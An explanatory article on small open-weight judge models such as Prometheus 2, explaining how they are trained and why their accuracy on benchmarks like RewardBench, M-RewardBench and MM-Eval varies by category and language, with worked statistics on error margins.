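# Small open judge models: why their accuracy varies by category and language, and what that means for automatic grading

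## Judge models and the tests that measure them

A judge model is a language model that grades the output of other language models. For instance, a developer who has retrained a chatbot can ask the old and new versions a few hundred questions and have a judge score the replies. Researchers also use judges to rank competing models, to pick the best of several drafts, and to supply the grades used to train new models. Much of this work relies on large commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Since 2024, several teams have released smaller judges whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run.

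A small judge model can pick the better answer in nine pairs out of ten on ordinary chat questions but do no better than chance on harder ones. It can also grade well in one language and near chance in another. Possible causes of this variation include the general-purpose model the judge is built on, its additional training, the grading prompt, and the tests themselves. Every explanation relies on test scores, so it matters what the tests contain.

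### Why people replace human raters

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls human evaluation the gold standard for conversational ability, but it does not scale and other teams cannot reproduce it. In two widely used collections of human preferences that the paper cites, annotators agreed on only 66% and 63% of pairs, where random picking would give 50%. Human evaluation probably becomes less reliable as models improve. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters without expert knowledge fall back on surface signs of correctness once the answers get sophisticated. A model judge is faster and cheaper, and fatigue does not affect its grading.

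The case for a small open judge over GPT-4 is mostly practical. Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *GLIDER*, first point out that some institutions cannot send customer data to an outside company. They add that judges of 70 billion parameters or more are too slow and expensive to serve as guardrails, which check each reply while a system is in use. The company Flow AI, in its technical report *Flow Judge*, adds that the owner of a closed model can change it without notice, so that last month's scores are no longer comparable with this month's. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, object that nobody outside knows what a closed model was trained on, which undermines fairness and reproducibility. All three teams have a judge of their own to promote, and none of these arguments is about whether a small judge grades well.

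### What a judge receives and what it returns

Judges work in two formats. In direct assessment the judge gives one answer a score, usually a whole number from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison it sees two answers to the same prompt and names the better one. Kim and colleagues write direct assessment as a function:

f(i, r, a, e) → (v, s), with s in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

Here i is the instruction given to the graded model, r is its response, a is a reference answer that would earn full marks, and e is the rubric, which contains the criterion and a description of each score. The judge writes verbal feedback v before the score s because earlier work had found that this order brings scores closer to human ones. In pairwise comparison, the judge takes two responses instead of one and returns the label of the winner. In Prometheus 2, the pairwise rubric contains only the criterion, without score descriptions.

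Suppose a judge model is grading a response to an instruction to explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon seems to change shape. The rubric's criterion is scientific accuracy in plain words, and it describes each score. A 5 means correct and easy to follow, and a 2 means easy to follow but wrong on the main point. The reference answer says that the Sun always lights half of the Moon and that we see more or less of the lit half as the Moon goes round us. The response says, in a friendly tone, that the Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon. A good judge writes that the response confuses the phases with an eclipse and gives it a 2, while a judge that attends mainly to tone might give it a 4.

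Researchers check direct assessment by correlating the judge's scores with those of people or of a stronger model. They check pairwise comparison by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that the test's builders marked as right. Researchers can also run a pairwise test on a judge that only does direct assessment by having it score the two answers separately. With five possible scores, the two answers will often tie, so researchers have to decide how ties count toward accuracy.

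### The judges

Developers build a judge of this kind by taking an existing general-purpose model, called the backbone, and fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on examples of grading.

| Judge | Parameters | Backbone | Languages of the training data | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 7 billion | Mistral 7B | English | May 2024 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 8x7 billion | Mixtral 8x7B | English | May 2024 |
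| Flow Judge | 3.8 billion | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | English | September 2024 |
| Hercule | 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One model each for Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu | October 2024 |
| Glider | 3.8 billion | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | English | December 2024 |
| M-Prometheus | 3, 7 and 14 billion | Qwen2.5-Instruct | English, Chinese, French, Greek, Hindi and Portuguese | April 2025 |

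8x7B denotes a mixture of experts, in which each layer has eight alternative blocks and uses only two of them for any given word. The model has about 47 billion parameters in total, so it is small only compared with the commercial models. Flow Judge's date comes from *Phi-4 as an LLM Evaluator* (Vaahtio, 2025), and its language comes from the model card that Flow AI published with the weights.

The language column needs two qualifications. Hercule reads the instruction and the response in a language such as Telugu, but the rubric, the reference answer and its own feedback are in English. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out in *M-Prometheus* that Hercule also cannot do pairwise comparison. M-Prometheus was trained on more than its six languages, because Pombal and colleagues added graded translations from English into eight languages. Six of those eight (Czech, German, Japanese, Russian,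 Spanish and Ukrainian) appear nowhere else in the new data.

The judges in the table are also related. Glider and Flow Judge share a backbone but differ in their training data. Hercule was trained on a machine translation of the direct-assessment data used for Prometheus 2, and M-Prometheus builds on the same English collections. Nearly all the grades in these training sets came from bigger models: GPT-4 for Prometheus 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Flow Judge, Llama-3.1-70B for most of Glider's data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the new part of M-Prometheus. A small judge therefore largely learns to reproduce a larger model's grading on the kinds of text that the small judge's developers chose to include.

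### RewardBench: four categories, four different tasks

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is an English test built for reward models, but it can also be used to test judge models. Reward models give each answer a single number without explanation, and developers use them to train chatbots. The test contains 2,985 prompts in four categories, and each prompt has a chosen answer and a rejected one.

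The 358 Chat pairs come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two collections of open-ended questions. The gap in quality between the two answers is usually wide. A hundred pairs compare GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, an early small chatbot, and the MT-Bench pairs match an answer rated 9 or 10 out of 10 with one rated 5 or lower. A judge could do well here just by preferring the more fluent and complete reply.

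That preference is a handicap in Chat Hard. Of its 456 pairs, 37 are MT-Bench pairs with close ratings, and the other 419 are the whole of LLMBar, a data set that Zeng and colleagues built. A hundred of the LLMBar pairs are natural ones from existing preference data, which the team filtered and edited until one answer was objectively better. The other 319 are adversarial. For the largest group of these, the team took an instruction and searched the same collection for a similar but different one. A weak model's answer to the original instruction served as the right answer, and a stronger answer to the similar instruction, written by a better model or sometimes a person, served as the wrong one. For another group, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction. For a third, it directly wrote an answer that looked good but was unhelpful. The team composed the rest by hand.

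In an invented pair of this style, the instruction is to explain in one sentence how a bicycle pump works. The right answer is that pushing the handle squeezes the air in the cylinder and forces it through a valve into the tyre. The wrong answer is a five-step guide to inflating a tyre, with a tip on finding the correct pressure. It is longer, friendlier and better laid out, but it doesn't explain how the pump works.

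Zeng and colleagues then filtered the candidate pairs using four judges based on ChatGPT. Each judge graded every pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts per pair, and the team discarded a pair if most of its verdicts were correct. The adversarial pairs are therefore hard partly because the team selected ones that a 2023 model often misjudged, which puts any judge that makes similar errors at a disadvantage. The labels look sound, since expert annotators agreed on 94% of a sample.

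The safety category has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the prompt is dangerous or offensive, and the right answer is a refusal. In the other 250, from a data set called XSTest, the prompt contains an alarming word but asks for something harmless, and the right answer is a helpful reply.

Reasoning has 1,431 pairs. Of these, 447 contain a correct solution to a mathematics problem and a faulty one written by a model. The other 984 contain working code and a version with a bug, and the two often differ by only one or two tokens (words or pieces of words). These code pairs cover only 164 programming problems, each in six programming languages.

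RewardBench has a harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

### Two ways to test other languages

The quickest way to get a multilingual test is to translate an English one. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate (apparently counting Chinese twice, once for each script). They dropped items that make sense only in English, such as requests for rhymes or corrections of English grammar, and some technical items that translate badly. That left 2,869 pairs per language: 296 in Chat, 407 in Chat Hard, 736 in Safety and 1,430 in Reasoning. They also added 400 pairs of better and worse translations each for German and Chinese.

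Every language gets the same pairs in this design, so if a judge does worse in Turkish than in Spanish, the cause could be bad translation but not harder questions. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, scores fell by one to three points, so part of any gap between languages comes from the translation. To check whether the labels were still correct after translation, they had native speakers choose between the answers in a sample of pairs. Agreement with the original labels was 84% in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish, and it rose to between 94% and 98% after cleaning. The later figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the team also discussed disputed cases with the annotators, many of whom had preferred a helpful answer to a harmful request over a refusal.

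Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, object to wholesale translation on two grounds. It leaves stilted or wrong phrases that can sway a judge, and it cannot test problems that do not exist in English. Their own benchmark has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, though no subset covers all 18:

- Reasoning (1,970 pairs, 11 languages) takes school mathematics problems from a multilingual set. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote 32 solutions to each in the language of the question, and the team picked one that reached the right result and one that did not.
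- Chat (444 pairs, 7 languages) comes from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked.
- Linguistics (450 pairs, 6 languages) covers rhymes, alphabetical order and words that sound alike.
- Language Hallucination (1,203 pairs, 7 languages) sets a clean answer against a copy into which GPT-4o has inserted words from other languages.
- Safety (914 pairs, 10 languages) sets a refusal against a harmful answer. This one does use Google Translate, for the prompts and the harmful answers, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals.

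A sixth subset, Language Consistency, uses the same reading-comprehension tests in 122 languages, some intact and some scrambled. For each language, Son and colleagues measure the gap ΔS between a judge's average scores for the intact and scrambled tests. They divide each gap by the judge's largest gap in any language, then average the results. A judge tested only in English and Swahili, with gaps of 3 and 1.5 points, would get (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A value of 1 means that the judge separates intact from scrambled tests equally well in every language.

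MM-Eval's material is more natural, but its core pairs differ from one language to the next, so a gap between two languages may come from the questions. Son and colleagues saw this in their Reasoning subset, where judges did better in languages with little training data than in English. They attribute this to Qwen's wrong solutions being less convincing in those languages, and so easier to reject. Neither design can isolate the effect of language, so a finding that holds up on both is much stronger evidence than one that appears on only one.

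### Chance, and scores below it

Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so a score well below that cannot come from guessing. A judge that picks the wrong answer 80% of the time is responding to something real in the text, and reversing its verdicts would produce a decent judge. Lambert and colleagues found that UltraRM-13b, a reward model trained for helpfulness, preferred the refusal in only 18% of the pairs with dangerous requests but chose correctly in 95% of the pairs where helping was right. It strongly preferred compliance whether or not the request was dangerous.

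A judge with no bias can score below 50% if the test's code counts ties as errors. For example, a judge that ties on a fifth of the pairs and guesses on the rest will score about 40%. A judge's score also drops if the code counts verdicts it cannot parse as errors. Readers need to know how the test handled both cases before they interpret a low score as a preference for wrong answers.

A score of 50% is also ambiguous, because two strong biases can cancel out. Another reward model, Starling-RM-34B, averaged 57% on Chat Hard, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, it was right on 91% of the natural LLMBar pairs and 31% of the largest adversarial group, which suggests that few of its choices were random.

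A judge with a fixed preference can score differently on different tests. One that always prefers refusals scores 66% on RewardBench's Safety category (490 of 740 pairs) and 100% on MM-Eval's, where the refusal is always correct. One that always prefers compliance scores 34% on RewardBench's and 0% on MM-Eval's.

Overall scores hide most of this, and they depend on how testers average the results. Reasoning makes up half of the pairs in M-RewardBench, and Chat Hard makes up only 14%. A judge that is right on 50% of Chat Hard pairs and 90% of the pairs in each other category would average 80% over the four categories but 84% over all pairs. Pombal and colleagues average over categories for RewardBench but over pairs for each language of M-RewardBench, so their English and multilingual totals are not directly comparable.

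### How much of a score is luck

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to report the statistical precision of their test results. If a judge gets a fraction p of n pairs right, and those pairs resemble a random sample, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a Chat Hard score of 50% on the 407 pairs in one language of M-RewardBench, the standard error is √(0.25/407), or about 0.025, and the margin is about 5 points either way. Scores of 46% and 54% are therefore both consistent with random guessing.

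| Test and category, one language | Pairs | 95% margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench, Reasoning | 1,430 | ±2.6 points |
| M-RewardBench, Safety | 736 | ±3.6 |
| M-RewardBench, Chat Hard | 407 | ±4.9 |
| M-RewardBench, Chat | 296 | ±5.7 |
| MM-Eval, Reasoning (Telugu) | 222 | ±6.6 |
| MM-Eval, Safety | about 90 | ±10 |
| MM-Eval, Linguistics | 75 | ±11 |
| MM-Eval, Chat (French) | 45 | ±15 |
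| MM-Eval, Chat (Catalan) | 40 | ±15 |

The margins shrink as scores move away from 50%. At 90%, the one for M-RewardBench Chat is 3.4 points.

The margin for Reasoning is too optimistic, because a judge that spots a bug in the Python version of a problem will probably spot it in the Java version. If the judge always got all six versions of a problem right or all six wrong, the code part would amount to 164 independent pairs, with a margin near 8 points instead of 3. The true margin is somewhere between the two. Averaging over languages has the same problem, because the 9,361 verdicts on Chat Hard come from only 407 distinct pairs, each in 23 translations.

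MM-Eval's smallest cells contain too few pairs to support much by themselves. GPT-4's Chat scores have a standard deviation of 5.2 points across the seven languages, but sampling alone would produce a spread of about 6 with so few pairs per language, so the variation isn't evidence that GPT-4 grades some languages better than others. The small counts are useful for catching mistakes, however. In the per-language results for the open models, one score under Linguistics for Catalan is 82.93%. No whole number of correct answers out of 75 Linguistics pairs gives that figure, but 34 out of 41 does, and 41 is the number of Chinese Chat pairs. The row labels are misaligned, and Chat scores appear under the Linguistics heading.

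Comparisons between languages need even wider margins. For a judge that scores around 70%, a 20-point gap between Catalan and Chinese Chat on MM-Eval is about the largest that chance would plausibly produce. M-RewardBench allows narrower margins because it uses the same pairs in each language, so only the pairs that the judge gets right in one language and wrong in the other contribute to the error. If 60 of the 407 Chat Hard pairs change in this way, the margin on the difference is under 4 points, compared with about 7 for two unrelated samples of that size. Searching a whole table for the worst cell raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. Four categories in 23 languages make 92 cells, and about five of them would fall outside their margins even if the judge were equally accurate in every language.

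## Prometheus 2: strong on ordinary chat, at chance on hard pairs

Most of the training data for Prometheus 2, published in May 2024, derives from the data used to train an earlier judge, which Kim, Shin and colleagues presented in *Prometheus* (2023). GPT-4 produced this data, and the way it did so determined which differences between answers the judge could learn.

### How GPT-4 wrote the training data

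The 2023 team wanted a judge that could apply any rubric a user might write, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, then expanded the set to 1,000 by repeatedly showing GPT-4 four of them, asking it for a new one, and having it paraphrase the results. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, each with a reference answer.

Next, the team chose each score before the answer was written, the reverse of the usual order. It gave GPT-4 an instruction, its rubric, the reference answer and a score from 1 to 5, and asked for an answer that deserved that score, with feedback explaining why. Doing this five times for each of 20,000 instructions produced the Feedback Collection, a set of 100,000 graded answers with equal numbers at every score. A label of 3 therefore means that GPT-4 was asked to write a 3-point answer. GPT-4 was also told to use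 as many sentences as the reference answer, so that the judge would not learn to reward length. The team then fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat on this data.

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues paired the same answers to make a dataset of comparisons, the Preference Collection. Each of the 20,000 instructions has five answers, which make ten pairs, so there are 200,000 pairs in total. The answer with the higher target score counts as the winner. GPT-4 wrote new feedback for each pair, describing what the two answers share and where they differ. Five annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs and found that the feedback fitted the verdict in 99.5% of them, but the verdict itself could still be wrong.

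### Two judges merged into one

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each backbone, one on the Feedback Collection to give scores and one on the Preference Collection to compare answers. They then merged the two sets of weights. The simplest method is a weighted average:

θ = α·θ_d + (1 − α)·θ_p

Here θ_d is the weights of the scoring model, θ_p is the weights of the comparing model, and α is the share given to the scoring model. With α = 0.5, a weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. A variant called DARE-linear discards a random part of the changes that fine-tuning made to the backbone in each model, scales up the rest to compensate, and combines the two sets of changes.

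The paper is inconsistent about which method produced the 7B model. Its list of training settings gives plain averaging, but the text gives DARE-linear, and the published scores match the DARE-linear row in the comparison of methods. The choice makes little difference on the pairwise tests, where plain averaging reaches 78.1% and DARE-linear 78.4%.

Merging beat training one model on both collections, though not equally in both formats. For the Mistral backbone, the average correlation with GPT-4's scores was 0.62 after merging and 0.49 after joint training. (The paper gives a lower value elsewhere for one of the three correlations behind the 0.62, which would make the average 0.61.) On pairwise tests, the merged model scored 73.5% and the jointly trained model 73.1%, practically no difference. For Mixtral, merging helped in both formats. Merging two models trained on the same format brought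 no gain, so the benefit seems to come from combining the formats. The authors say they cannot fully explain why merging works.

### What the authors claimed

Kim and colleagues reported results on eight tests, four for each format, and concluded that Prometheus 2 agreed with people and with commercial models more closely than any other open judge they tried. These are the pairwise accuracies, without the pairs that human raters called a tie:

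| Test | Untuned Mistral 7B | Prometheus 2 7B | Untuned Mixtral 8x7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH Alignment | 67.4 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 85.5 | 91.0 |
| MT Bench Human Judgment | 63.8 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 |
| Auto-J Eval | 60.9 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Preference Bench (in-domain) | 79.4 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 90.7 | 85.5 |

HHH Alignment has 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Auto-J Eval is the in-domain test for Auto-J, another judge model. Preference Bench is the in-domain test for Prometheus 2, made in the same way as the Preference Collection.

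Judge training improved both backbones on every test, but by very different amounts. The 7B model gained 14 points on Auto-J Eval, while the 8x7B model gained half a point on MT Bench. The claim to be the best open judge is better supported for the larger model. On HHH Alignment, the 7B model scores below the untuned Mixtral and ten points below PairRM, a reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters, though HHH Alignment is an in-domain test for PairRM.

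Prometheus 2 trails GPT-4 on the three tests with human labels but beats it on the test in the last row, where GPT-4 wrote the answers to specification. The 7B model even beats the 8x7B model on that test.

### How far the in-domain result carries

Direct assessment shows the same split more sharply. Deshpande and colleagues give these correlations in the Glider paper of December 2024:

| Test | Prometheus 2 7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B | GPT-4o |
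|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench (in-domain) | 0.882 | 0.898 | 0.810 |
| FLASK | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.610 |
| BigGen Bench | 0.392 | 0.524 | 0.614 |
| SummEval, coherence | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.419 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.216 | 0.287 | 0.312 |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.188 | 0.320 | 0.550 |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.134 | 0.293 | 0.522 |

FLASK and BigGen Bench contain answers to varied instructions. For SummEval, three experts rated summaries of 100 news articles on four criteria. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the reference scores that the judge's scores account for. For the 7B model, that share is 78% on Feedback Bench, 15% on BigGen Bench and between 2% and 6% on SummEval.

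Deshpande and colleagues were promoting a competing judge, but their evaluation setup did not cause the fall from 0.88, because the developers, Kim and colleagues, also found it. They report 0.403 for the 7B model on BigGen Bench without reference answers and 0.455 with them. SummEval is also hard for GPT-4o, especially on relevance, so the low figures there are partly due to the test.

Feedback Bench probably overstates the judge's ability for two reasons. First, its labels are the scores GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answers, and a judge trained on 100,000 such answers can learn what a 2-point or 4-point answer by GPT-4 typically looks like. When GPT-4 grades the Feedback Bench answers in the usual way, its correlation with those labels is only 0.753, well below that of either small judge. Second, the answers are spread evenly over the five scores, and correlations tend to be higher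 when quality varies widely than when most answers are of similar quality, as the output of real models often is.

The original Prometheus, from 2023, showed the same pattern. The 13B version's scores correlated at 0.860 with the labels for new rubrics on Feedback Bench, but at 0.466 and 0.473 with GPT-4's scores on two outside tests, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench. Kim and colleagues suggested that the gap arose because the training instructions were long and detailed while the outside ones were short. Their best-known result, a correlation of 0.897 with human raters against 0.882 for GPT-4, comes from 45 items that excluded mathematics and code. With so few items, the 95% interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94. That range includes GPT-4's 0.882, so the result doesn't show that either judge is better.

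Some of the disagreement with people comes from the judges' inconsistency. In the 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues had each judge score the same answers three times with random sampling. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The 7B model scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on three tests, and GPT-4 between 0.74 and 0.84. With these settings, it makes sense to average several runs of the 7B model, as Kim and colleagues did for their own correlations.

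### The English RewardBench profile

Lambert and colleagues tested both models on RewardBench in 2024:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 85.5 | 49.1 | 78.7 | 76.5 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 93.0 | 47.1 | 83.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, untuned | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |

With 456 Chat Hard pairs, the 95% margin around a score of 50% is 4.6 points, so both Prometheus 2 models' scores are consistent with guessing. The larger model has a backbone with more than six times as many parameters as the smaller one's, but it got about nine fewer of these pairs right, a difference well within the noise. On the easier Chat pairs, it got 27 more right out of 358, which is a real improvement.

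These totals may also hide opposite biases, as Starling-RM-34B's did. If the 7B model were right on 85% of the 137 non-adversarial Chat Hard pairs, its overall score of 49.1% would mean it was right on only about 34% of the 319 adversarial pairs, a clear preference for the wrong answer.

The 7B model's Safety and Reasoning scores need a correction. Deshpande and colleagues give 77.1 for Safety and 76.5 for Reasoning, and the RewardBench paper confirms the Reasoning score, so any table with these two numbers the other way round is wrong. The swap doesn't change the average, which Pombal and colleagues give as 72.05, the mean of 85.5, 49.1, 77.1 and 76.5. Lambert and colleagues found 78.7 for Safety rather than 77.1. The difference is about 12 pairs out of 740, and a slightly different evaluation setup could account for it.

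The Chat score also depends heavily on which pairs are used. In 2025, Pombal and colleagues ran both models on the English part of MM-Eval. On Chat pairs, the 7B model scored 63% and the 8x7B model 65%, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. On Reasoning pairs, they scored 48% and 55%, compared with 79% for GPT-4o. Each category has only about a hundred English pairs, so the margins of error are close to ten points, but the 7B model's 63% on Chat is still far below its 85.5% on RewardBench. Prometheus 2 is strong on ordinary chat when one answer is much better than the other, as is usually the case in RewardBench.

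The gap in Reasoning may partly reflect style. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a model wrote only the faulty solution, so its style could reveal which solution was wrong. In MM-Eval, the same model wrote both solutions.

### Why the hard pairs stay hard

Mixtral, the backbone of the larger Prometheus 2 model, holds some information that separates the hard pairs, which is evidence against the backbone simply being too weak. Lambert and colleagues measured how much more probable Mixtral's chat training had made each answer, compared with the base model, and picked the answer with the larger increase. This was right on 64.0% of Chat Hard pairs, 17 points above the judge built from the same model. The gap doesn't show that judge training destroyed 17 points of ability, because the two scores come from different methods. When Lambert and colleagues left out the comparison with the base model,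 the Chat Hard score fell by 28.5 points. A fair test would prompt Mixtral without judge training to judge the same pairs with the same instructions. For the smaller Prometheus 2 model, the backbone clearly matters to the overall score. Pombal and colleagues trained several backbones on the Prometheus 2 data, and RewardBench averages ranged from 70.8% with Mistral to 77.7% with Qwen2.5-7B.

Another possible cause is that many of the training pairs are too easy. Of the ten pairs for each instruction, four are one point apart, three are two points apart, two are three apart and one is four apart. So in more than half of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote the answers to be at least two points apart. The difference can be obvious. In one example from the data for M-Prometheus, which Pombal and colleagues built in much the same way, the instruction asks for a waste-management plan for a textile factory, and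 the criterion is clear organisation. One answer is a single rambling paragraph and the other is a numbered plan with headings.

But easy pairs can't fully explain why Prometheus 2 does better on ordinary chat. If it failed whenever the answers were close, it should also do badly on MT Bench's human preferences, where raters compared real chatbots. There the 7B model is 9 points behind GPT-4, about the same as in RewardBench Chat, while in Chat Hard it is 25 points behind.

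The training data seems to contain few pairs, if any, like those in the largest adversarial group in Chat Hard, where the wrong answer responds to a different instruction. GPT-4 wrote every answer in the Feedback Collection, including the 1-point ones, as a response to the given instruction. Training would therefore have done little to teach Prometheus 2 to check first whether an answer addresses the question. This explanation is conjecture. Testing it would mean retraining the judge with such pairs added, or with only the one-point pairs kept, and neither Prometheus paper includes that experiment.

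A third possibility is that the judge learned from GPT-4 to favor polished answers. Unless the rubric was about brevity, the prompt for the reference answers asked for text "as detailed as possible". It also asked for several paragraphs, a list or a series of steps, and for an answer that looked like one from a well-prompted GPT-4. A judge trained on this material could easily learn to treat detail and layout as signs of quality. One example in the 2023 paper seems to fit this explanation. A program was supposed to count how often a certain word appears in a file, but a mistake made it count every word. GPT-4 identified the mistake and gave the program 3 out of 5. Prometheus gave it a 5, calling it correct, efficient and well documented.

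Kim and colleagues tested for one form of this bias by comparing the lengths of answers that received each score on Feedback Bench and Vicuna Bench. They found that neither GPT-4 nor Prometheus favoured longer answers, but pointed out that these tests contain no answers designed to exploit such a preference. Chat Hard contains many. They did not test for a preference for layout or tone. It is also hard to blame the teacher, GPT-4, because it gets about three quarters of the Chat Hard pairs right, so any preference it has for polished answers usually doesn't stop it from choosing the correct one. If Prometheus 2 did inherit that preference, it did not inherit the checking that keeps GPT-4's preference under control.

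The explanation with the most experimental support is the lack of reference answers. All the training examples include one, while RewardBench supplies only the prompt and the two answers. In 2023, Kim and colleagues argued that a reference answer spares the judge from having to solve the problem itself. When they trained a 7B judge without reference answers, its correlation on Feedback Bench with new rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.626. In 2024, Kim and colleagues left the training alone and removed the reference answers only at test time, measuring the correlation with human scores on FLASK:

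| Judge | With reference answer | Without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Mistral 7B | 0.374 | 0.331 | 0.043 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.120 |
| Untuned Mixtral 8x7B | 0.386 | 0.377 | 0.009 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.411 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.063 |

Judge training made both models better on FLASK, even without a reference answer, but it also made them more dependent on one. Removing the reference answer mattered much less on BigGen Bench, where both Prometheus 2 models and GPT-4 lost about 0.05.

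All of this evidence is about giving scores, whereas RewardBench is about choosing between two answers. The Chat pairs also come without reference answers, and the 8x7B model gets 93% of them right, so the missing references alone can't explain the low Chat Hard scores. The judge can pick the better answer in an easy pair from its general quality, but in a hard pair it has to work out what a correct answer would contain, which the reference gave it during training. This explanation fits the numbers, but the Prometheus papers don't test it. A simple test would be to write a reference answer for each of the 456 Chat Hard prompts and run Prometheus 2 again. If the score stayed near 50%, the missing references would not be the cause.

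## Four fine-tuned judges tested outside their training tasks

Other judges also do much worse on tests outside their training domain. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four judges from 2023, including the first Prometheus, each on the tests that the other judges' developers had built. They released the first version of the study in March 2024 and published the study in the proceedings of the ACL conference in July 2025.

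| Judge | Backbone | Answers in the training data | Task in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Vicuna | From 11 models | Scoring two answers side by side |
| PandaLM 7B | LLaMA | From 5 models | Choosing the better of two answers |
| Auto-J 13B | Llama 2 Chat | From existing preference data | Choosing between two answers, or scoring one |
| Prometheus 7B and 13B | Llama 2 Chat | From GPT-4 | Scoring one answer |

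### Swapping the tests

The first three columns give the percentage of correct verdicts on pairs, and the last gives the correlation with the Prometheus test's labels.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B, choosing | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
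| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Prometheus 13B beats GPT-4 on the test built for it but correctly judges only 24.6% of the pairs in *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023). Each verdict can be a win for either answer or a tie, so random picking would score about 33%. Much of the shortfall came from the unfamiliar format, because Prometheus had never been trained to choose between two answers. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, it reached 54.2%, which closed half of its gap to GPT-4.

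The judges did better on new data in a familiar format. On PandaLM's test, Auto-J beat PandaLM, and JudgeLM was less than a point behind. All three pairwise judges beat GPT-3.5 on that test. But on JudgeLM's pairs, PandaLM scored 16 points below JudgeLM.

Conversations with several turns were another unfamiliar format. On MT-Bench, the four judges scored between 49% and 55%, and GPT-4 scored 67%.

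The JudgeLM team had already found a milder version of this problem. Judges they trained without reference answers did badly when given one, and vice versa. To address this, they mixed both kinds of example in training.

### Wrong answers that are better written

Huang and colleagues also ran the judges on LLMBar, the source of most Chat Hard pairs, including the adversarial ones in which the wrong answer is polished. The last column below shows the average across the four adversarial groups, weighted by size.

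| Judge | Natural | Similar instruction, found | Similar instruction, by GPT-4 | Unhelpful answer by GPT-4 | Written by hand | All adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 62.0 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 28 |
| PandaLM 7B | 59.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 42.6 | 26.1 | 23 |
| Auto-J 13B | 70.0 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 46.8 | 23.9 | 25 |
| Prometheus 7B | 53.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 23 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 62.0 | 26.9 | 42.4 | 55.3 | 34.8 | 37 |
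| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 71 |

A judge that guessed on the 319 adversarial pairs would almost always score between 44% and 56%. Scores of 23% to 28% therefore suggest a systematic preference for the wrong answer, and the most obvious possible cause is the quality of the writing. Huang and colleagues name formality and length but did not test them separately.

Ties could account for part of the Prometheus result, because Prometheus scores answers one at a time and the paper does not explain how ties counted on this test. For ties alone to produce 23% accuracy, Prometheus would have to tie on 54% of the adversarial pairs and get half of the rest right. PandaLM chooses between the answers directly and scored just as low, so a real preference for the wrong answer is more likely.

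The preference is strongest when the wrong answer is a good reply to a different instruction. On the 47 pairs where GPT-4 wrote an unhelpful answer to the right instruction, the three pairwise judges scored 43% to 47%, which is consistent with guessing. This fits the explanation suggested for Prometheus 2, that the judge does not first check whether an answer addresses the question.

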